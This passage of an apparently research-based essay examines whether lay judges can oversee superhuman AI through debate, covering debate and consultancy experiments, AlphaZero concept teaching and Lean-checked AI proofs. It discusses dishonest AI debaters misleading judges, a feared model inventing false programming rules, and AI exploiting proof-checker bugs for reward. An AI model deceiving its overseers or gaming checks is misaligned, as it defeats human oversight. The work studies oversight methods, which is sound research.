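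The judge's concepts also matter when Alice tries to make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence will make it stable, but they ask whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. In the iceberg debate, Alice might offer a calculation with forces, a calculation with energy, and a test with an ice cube in a full glass. A layperson could easily count these as three independent reasons, even though both calculations rest on the same laws of mechanics and a mistake in applying those laws to the iceberg could make both wrong.

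Li and colleagues prove that no method that only queries the black box for verdicts can do substantially better than theirs on this class of problems. They conclude that further progress requires assumptions about how human judgement works. For concept gaps, a natural first step would be to find out which claims laypeople judge badly and which misconceptions they share, as Hestenes and colleagues did for force.

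## What have later experiments with non-expert judges shown?

The 2019 physics debates tested a real concept gap, in which judges had to follow arguments that depended on concepts they didn't know, but they produced few accuracy figures. Later experiments report many more figures, but most tested an easier kind of gap. Some judges lacked information, such as the contents of a story. Others faced a skill gap, where the debaters were better at reasoning or calculating with ideas the judge already had. Very few judges in these experiments faced a concept gap.

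### Judges who lacked a text

When Michael and colleagues hid a science fiction story from the judges, the judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate was no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

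Judges in the human debates seem to have made mistakes mostly because they lacked evidence. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or passage in the story. In 33 percent, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or right after changing their mind, so nobody could correct their final reasoning.

In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid a text from the judges, but used AI debaters. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts. More persuasive consultants made the verdicts worse, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

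### Judges who lacked skill

Kenton and colleagues then tested how much of this benefit remains when no text is hidden from the judge, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate beat letting the judge answer alone. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters and the judge had the same material, debate did little or no better than the judge alone. Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat.

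One of their tasks without a hidden text was GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators called the questions "Google-proof" because skilled people from other fields mostly got them wrong even with web access. This suggests that the questions probably require concepts that non-experts lack. But AI judges are trained on a great deal of science, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how well a person new to the concepts would judge.

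*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with a critic than when the proposer defended its answer alone. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

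Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 31 percent when it had one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

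Elasky and colleagues describe one success in detail. The problem asked for a tree, a network that branches out from a root, with *n* points and a given total *s* of subtree sizes. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything that branches from it. The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has *n* points and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one each:

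*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

The proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*. The judge accepted this program when it had no critic, but with a critic's help it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total could not be lower than 5, and rejected the program. The critic turned a hard judgement into a small calculation, much as supporters of debate hope. But the judge could do that calculation only because it already knew what a tree and a subtree were.

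### Judges who could not program

A group at New York University set out to test a much larger gap in expertise. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they ran two pilots with five people who had never programmed. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose which output the function would produce. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

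In one question from the first pilot, judges had to decide whether a function given the numbers 8 and 3 outputs 222 or 22. The correct answer is 222. The function writes down the remainder when 8 is divided by 3, which is 2. It then subtracts 3 and repeats the process with 5 and with 2, writing another 2 each time, and stops when the number falls below zero. The wrong answer, 22, is 8 written in base 3 (2 × 3 + 2 = 8). The function looks like a base converter, but a working converter would divide by 3 at each step, not subtract it. A debater could make a good case for 22 by explaining what the function seems designed to do. Both of the wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on this question.

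The judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot. In consultancy, they were right in all 10 cases in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The researchers treated these high consultancy scores as a sign that the experiment had failed, because they wanted to imitate a system that can exploit a person's ignorance, and their dishonest advisers almost never fooled a judge. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and once claimed that the text "Hello world" metaphorically met a condition about sentences starting with "I". Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions mentioned misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions, the honest models also made too many mistakes. The researchers dropped the project in this form and did not count the result against debate.

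The judges' comments are still some of the best evidence about a concept gap. One judge reported following the computation step by step and working out one of the two answers on their own, so a person with no programming experience may be able to learn enough in one session to trace a short function. Others relied on signs that take no programming knowledge to spot, such as an adviser contradicting itself or refusing to explain a claim. One judge trusted a consultant mainly because it gave the same evidence however the question was worded, but a consistent liar could do that too.

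The judges had a search engine but rarely used it, and several times they searched only for a variable's name. Programmers choose these names freely, so the searches could not explain anything about Python. These judges did not know which words in the code were part of the language, so they did not know what to look up. The researchers worried that a capable, dishonest model could invent a consistent set of false Python rules that a judge would never check.

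*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses only difficult questions on which two expert models independently give different answers. Each model starts from its own answer, so researchers may no longer need to have a model defend an answer other than its own.

### Judges who already had an opinion

Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges would start without a view. Real judges often have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges for their views on COVID-19, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical. The judges ruled on factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI advisers, which were both versions of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them.

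Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant, but debate raised their accuracy from 62 to 69 percent.

Consultancy did the most harm when the judge had chosen the correct answer and the consultant argued against it. This happened in 140 sessions, and the judge gave up the correct answer in about half of them. The judges' confidence did not help much in spotting such errors. Their Brier score after consultancy was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50 percent. After debate it was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

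In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a different prior belief, that the AI is usually right. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

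The list did not help. Participants who had it answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, meaning the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a person confirms can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. A judge who checks the undisputed parts of an argument could become more confident in a wrong conclusion in the same way.

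Ten other people answered the questions with web searches but no AI. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50 and 58 percent. The group is tiny, but its wider spread would make sense if GPT-4's answers pulled the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own accuracy.

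In an earlier part of the project, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was right on three of them. To test whether hearing both sides helps, half of the people first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on the question the model got wrong. The other half scored 69 percent overall, significantly below the model's 75 percent.

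Such results cast doubt on an encouraging earlier finding by Bowman and colleagues that people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The conference version of the confirmation bias paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalyses their transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though hard questions may simply take longer to discuss.

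A made-up example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions, and the model is right on 70 percent of questions of every kind. If the person defers on the rest, the pair scores

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.

The person and the model together score 12 points higher than the model alone, even though the person has not evaluated any arguments. This advantage disappears once the model has all the knowledge the person has, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

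### Facts about ten technologies

Carro and colleagues studied several of these questions together in experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological developments including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, mirror life and exoplanets. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues kept the groups who chose the true and the false statement roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, went through a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

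The *p*-values in the table below are adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a result this large.

| Procedure | Number | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question before and after | 92 people | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent | .028 |
| Consultancy, same question before and after | 80 people | 51.3 percent | 48.8 percent | 1.0 |
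| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6 percent | 58.4 percent | 1.0 (compared with guessing) |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8 percent | 65.3 percent | .028 |

In the first row, which covers debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed from right to wrong. After consultancy, about as many people switched to the right answer as to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

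The final accuracy of 57.6 percent, or 53 right answers out of 92, is still low. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The improvement looks large partly because the group started below chance. Accuracy among people who began with the false general belief rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

High confidence helped somewhat to identify correct verdicts. Among people who judged the question they had just seen debated, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. An overseer who kept only the high-confidence verdicts would discard almost three-quarters of the total, and a quarter of those kept would be wrong.

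These questions mainly tested an information gap. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. In the first round, which the debaters wrote at the same time, one mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde, or believes the first debater about it, can answer the question without knowing anything about shock waves. Another question was whether the supercomputer Frontier reached a billion billion calculations per second in 2022. The statement being judged explains the term "exascale", so the judge only has to find out whether Frontier reached that speed.

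Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the statements were hard to judge because their content was specialised, not because they required long chains of reasoning, and that no experts in these fields checked them. They suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges they tested, whose training data probably included most of the facts. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 percent.

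### Did the benefit carry over to related questions?

The third row of the table shows results for participants who answered a different question after the debate. Someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers to such questions. If so, the judges would have learned something more general than the answer to one question.

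But the figures do not show this. The 50.6 percent before the debate and the 58.4 percent afterwards are for different questions, and the later ones may have been easier. Nobody answered the later questions without first reading a debate, so the 58.4 percent can be compared only with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 49 to 67 percent, includes that 50 percent.

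Carro and colleagues also argue that accuracy was almost the same whether the final question was the one debated (57.6 percent) or a related one (58.4 percent). With groups of this size, however, true accuracy on the related questions could be about 13 points lower, which would erase most of the 16-point gain from debate. People who started with the false general belief went from 31 to 48 percent, as one would expect if they had learned something general, but that change was not statistically significant either.

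Even a clear result would have shown only a modest kind of transfer. A person who learns that Concorde carried passengers can reasonably infer that a later crash may have involved a commercial flight. That inference requires only a new fact, whereas the question about the puck on ice requires a new concept.

### Three judges instead of one

In the experiments with people, accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate but never met. Weighting the votes by confidence produced 47 correct group verdicts out of 72, and a simple majority produced 45, so the weighting made little difference. In a separate experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy. People were right 63 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after talking it over.

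Voting helps when judges are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This gives about 0.65 for *p* = 0.6 and about 0.35 for *p* = 0.4, so a vote among judges who are usually wrong is right less often than one of them alone. Similarly, in the experiment's weighted votes, groups where most members began with the true general belief reached 86 percent, while groups where most began with the false one reached only 44 percent.

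Most people without training share many misconceptions about physics, so a larger panel of laypeople could be more likely to make an error about force. Adding judges would help only if enough of them understood the concept or if the debate corrected the majority.

### What the experiments leave untested

The following table sorts the experiments by what the judges mainly lacked.

| Experiment | Judges | What they mainly lacked | Gap |
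|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story | Information |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models | A story | Information |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | An article, or the debaters' ability | Information or skill |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Ability in coding and logic | Skill |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Findings about COVID-19 | Information |
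| Recchia and colleagues | People | Knowledge of law, surgery and Lojban | Information and some concepts |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Facts about new technologies | Information |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | People | The basics of programming | Concepts |

The questions in Recchia and colleagues' study are hard to classify. A legal question may depend on a concept that takes a student weeks to learn, but in one of the Lojban questions, the two translations differed by one word, which a participant could look up in a dictionary. Only the New York University pilots were designed to test a gap in basic understanding, and they had five judges and unconvincing liars.

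None of these experiments measured whether judges had learned a concept. To do that, researchers would need to record the verdict and also give judges a transfer test before and after the debate. For a debate about the iceberg with the air bubble, judges could first answer questions about balloons, loaded boats and objects sinking in oil, then answer new questions of the same kind afterwards. Half the judges should get the two sets in the opposite order, so that higher scores on an easier second set are not mistaken for learning.

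The experiment would also need a group that takes both tests without hearing any arguments. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a comparison of this kind to measure whether a machine's explanations teach people anything. One group studies examples, another studies the machine's explanation, and both then work on new cases. The effect of the explanation is the difference between their average scores:

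effect = *τ*(explained) − *τ*(unaided).

In the iceberg experiment, the scores would be gains from the first test to the second. If judges improved from 30 to 50 percent after a debate, and people who heard no debate improved from 30 to 38 percent just by taking the test twice, the debate would account for 12 points of the judges' 20-point gain.

A third group of judges should go through a consultancy. Their transfer tests would show whether a false explanation leaves people with a misconception, as the video about stored force did. Researchers should also ask all the judges how well they think they understood, to find out whether debate brings those ratings closer to their test results or only makes them more confident.

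Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. With 90 people per group and one question each, a difference between two groups has to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people per group. Asking each person ten transfer questions would reduce that number and make it harder to pass by luck.

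The most informative comparison would be between judges who pass the transfer test and judges who fail it. If both groups choose the right debater equally often, debate can work without teaching the concept, as Shah expects. If only those who pass choose well, debate can't work faster than the judge learns.

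## How well do experts absorb ideas found by machines?

Experts have most of what a layperson judge lacks. They know their field's vocabulary and standard methods, have solved many problems in it, and can usually spend far more than ten minutes on a new idea. Their progress in learning from an AI system's discovery in their own field is therefore roughly the most we could hope for from a layperson. One experiment measured this progress directly in chess champions. In mathematics, the evidence comes from what mathematicians wrote while trying to read the proofs that AI systems found in autumn 2026.

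### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

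They represent a concept as a list of numbers, *v*. For every position on the board, each layer of AlphaZero's neural network also produces a list of numbers, *z*, with 16,384 entries in one of the layers they used. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, the researchers took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose and a worse one that it rejected. They then searched for a *v* with few non-zero entries that scores at least as high on the chosen sequence at every step *t*:

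*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

The plus sign marks the chosen sequence and the minus sign the rejected one. For example, if a layer had only three entries, and these were (3, 1, 0) in the chosen sequence and (1, 1, 2) in the rejected one, then *v* = (1, 0, 0) would give the chosen sequence a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The inequality reverses when the plan is to prevent something. Nobody has to know in advance what the concept means.

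To find ideas the program learned late, the search used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of these ideas were still useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately. That removed another 27.1 percent of what was left, so out of every 1,000 candidates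 about

1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 17

passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but the concept was not named or explained in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

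| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, which lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players learn early to avoid this trade, because by the usual count a queen is worth 9 points and a knight and a bishop are worth 6 together. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. Yet Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly what this puzzle has in common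 with another example of the same concept, so a person can apparently begin to use such an idea before anyone can state it.

All four players improved on the new puzzles, which were a mild test of transfer. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players. They did have a control for the AI student, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have improved partly because they learned that these puzzles reward strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but argue that champions already look for such moves routinely. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally strange moves from unrelated concepts would have helped to test this explanation.

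The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes in that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.3, the average gain would still be more than twice the standard error. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

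### What the filter leaves out

The results show that grandmasters can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much, because the 13 concepts came from the roughly 2 percent that passed both filters. Passing the filters was also not a very good guide to what people can learn, since five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement. Some of the rejected concepts might have been easier for people to learn than for an earlier version of AlphaZero.

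The missing part may matter. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which produce its better play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

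A teacher can choose topics that students can learn, but a judge has to learn whatever concept the disputed argument depends on. An AI system with several correct arguments for the same answer could use a filter like this one to pick the most teachable. That would help when at least one of the arguments is teachable, but the study doesn't show how often that happens.

Laypeople would also start with much less knowledge than experts. Schut and colleagues recruited champions because they suspected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they expect other groups to need different teaching. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess isn't used to moving the bishop to e3, so they would have no reason to find the detour through g5 instructive.

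### Proofs that experts have worked through

The chess grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from, whereas mathematicians can read a machine's whole argument and in some cases have understood it within weeks.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much changing it tends to change the value. Roughly, the conjecture says that if the value varies substantially, at least one variable has some minimum influence that depends only on the polynomial's degree *d*, however many variables there are. It doesn't apply to the average of a million coin flips, which has degree 1 and no single influential flip, because that average hardly varies. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running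 an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture with a minimum influence of about 1/*d*⁶.

Four researchers at MIT and Stanford studied the proof and wrote an account of it for other experts. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), organises the proof around four main steps and connects each one to existing work in the field. It accepts a weaker bound than the original so that the main ideas stand out, and knowing what to leave out of a proof is usually a sign of having understood it. The researchers also had help from Anthropic's public models, so AI sped up both the discovery of the proof and their understanding of it.

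It is not clear how long they needed. They may have had several weeks, since the startup told Aaronson about the proof that long before announcing it in early November, and the account is dated 7 November. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He believed it because a computer had checked it and human experts had gone over it, and he added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. So one of the two people who posed the problem was relying on other experts and a computer check, as a layperson would.

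An expert can learn the outline of a proof even faster from someone who already understands it. In September, Tao (2026), a mathematician who works on fluid equations, wrote that Tristan Buckmaster had explained some key ideas of a new AI-assisted result to him over the phone. The proof extended an approach Tao already knew, and Buckmaster and his co-author Levent Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form. A layperson would lack Tao's background and, if only a machine had had the idea, would have no person who already understood it to explain it.

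### Proofs that nobody has digested

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

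After an evening with the paper, her first impression was that it had irrelevant citations, unexplained uses of earlier work and a strange recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness". She found it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state clearly what one component achieves, it had to combine claims from all over the text. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Part of her difficulty came from bad writing, which is fixable. The unfamiliar construction is closer to a real concept gap, and it slowed one of the people best prepared to understand it.

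The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to absorb. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In its most accessible form, it is the claim that treating each whole number *x* above 1 as having a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *n* that is off by no more than roughly √*n*. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000.

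A patient layperson can grasp that much in a few minutes, but the proof is much harder to follow. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

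*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shortened version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need about 23 years to read the original and a little over five weeks to read the shortened version. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be more readable.

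Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it proves none of them outright. The Lean proof includes proofs of all thirteen, so a computer has verified steps that the guide cannot yet explain to a human reader.

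Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow ranked first, and people can read it. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations ranked second, because its strategy is broadly clear but it still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof ranked last. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, though he thought it would help that mathematicians can ask Alpöge about it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would probably need years to be able to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

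This evidence consists of forecasts and first impressions from the weeks after each release, and AI tools for explaining proofs are improving. A judge also needs only a correct verdict, whereas mathematicians hope to use the ideas elsewhere. Still, people who have spent their careers in the field needed weeks to absorb a proof even when it went well, and may need years for the largest proofs. Physics students spent weeks on much simpler ideas.

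### What a proof checker replaces

The day after Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, so mathematicians did not have to wait years to accept it. Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier lines, definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Once it accepts a proof, people can know the conclusion holds without following the steps. This is the clearest case so far of people reliably judging superhuman reasoning without understanding it.

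The certificate depends on four checks: that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that it doesn't rely on an error in Lean itself. Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three. Rubinstein, for instance, had all 175,187 files compiled and then checked the theorems with a second, independently written program.

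A possible error in Lean is a serious concern, because rewarding a system for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting such an error. Aaronson notes that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such weaknesses. The communities responded by running several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Aaronson also observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

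Mechanical checking can do better than expert reading. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues translated into Lean a proof that about a hundred mathematicians had written over several decades. They found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different one. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt at the same theorem that its author had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months, and people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

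People still have to do the first check, on the meaning of the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had examined the formal statement long before anyone had a proof, because it was part of Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Newer or less famous results often haven't had that scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warns readers to test what AI-generated Lean code proves before relying on it. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's count for OpenAI's October release, in which about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code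 covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

An explanation that accompanies a checked proof may not match it either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. This doesn't make the theorem any less true, but a judge who learns from the written proof is learning an argument that the computer didn't check.

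People can also misread a theorem that a proof checker has correctly verified. After the announcement about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a computer science professor told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, for yes-or-no questions about random data, and Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected that kind to exist. It doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers.

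A proof checker would have helped in the iceberg debate, where the dishonest debater used "displacement" in two senses. A formal proof must use one definition throughout, so one of the two steps that used the word would have failed. But someone would first have had to state the puzzle formally, perhaps by assuming that the air weighs nothing, that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and that the water level depends on the total volume below the surface. A computer could then confirm immediately that the level stays the same, but not that these assumptions describe a real iceberg in a real tub. A judge who doubts one of them needs to know some physics to check it.

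Most questions people would ask a judge are of this kind or vaguer. For example, there is no agreed formal statement of whether a medical study supports a treatment or whether a particle accelerator design is safe. Debaters could write one and prove the conclusion from it, which would remove any dispute about the logic. They would then disagree about whether its definitions and assumptions describe the world accurately, and those may contain the concept the judge has not learned.

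## Could judges be taught, tested and chosen to close the gap?

A single argument may depend on several concepts that the judge has never met. Suppose a verdict needs *k* new concepts and the judge holds each one correctly with probability *p*. If these probabilities are independent, the judge holds all of the concepts with probability

*P* = *p*^*k*.

With five concepts and *p* = 0.8, this gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so a judge who probably understands any given concept is still likely to be missing at least one.

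A fixed time limit makes the problem worse, because the concepts have to share the teaching time. As an illustration with invented numbers, assume that every ten minutes of teaching halves the chance that the judge still lacks a concept. After *t* minutes on one concept,

*p* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10).

This assumption is probably generous, since the students in Sydney gained only about a quarter of the possible improvement from an 11-minute video. The table shows what one hour of teaching would achieve under it.

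| New concepts | Minutes on each | Chance of holding each | Chance of holding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 98 percent | 98 percent |
| 2 | 30 | 88 percent | 77 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 75 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 12 | 56 percent | 6 percent |

For a 90 percent chance of holding all five, the judge would need about 56 minutes on each, or more than four and a half hours in total.

Real concepts are not independent, which can greatly change the result. If the same 80 percent of judges grasp each of the five concepts, then 80 percent grasp all five, compared with 33 percent if the concepts were independent. But if every judge misses exactly one concept, and the misses are spread evenly, 80 percent still grasp any given concept and nobody grasps all five. Something like this could happen when similar concepts interfere with each other, as electric field and electric potential did for students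 at Ohio State.

Concepts also build on one another. Suppose a judge can learn each concept only after learning the previous one, and succeeds 80 percent of the time at each stage. The chance of learning the fifth is again 0.33, but an overseer would only need to test the fifth, because anyone who has learned it has also learned the other four.

### Refuting the wrong idea

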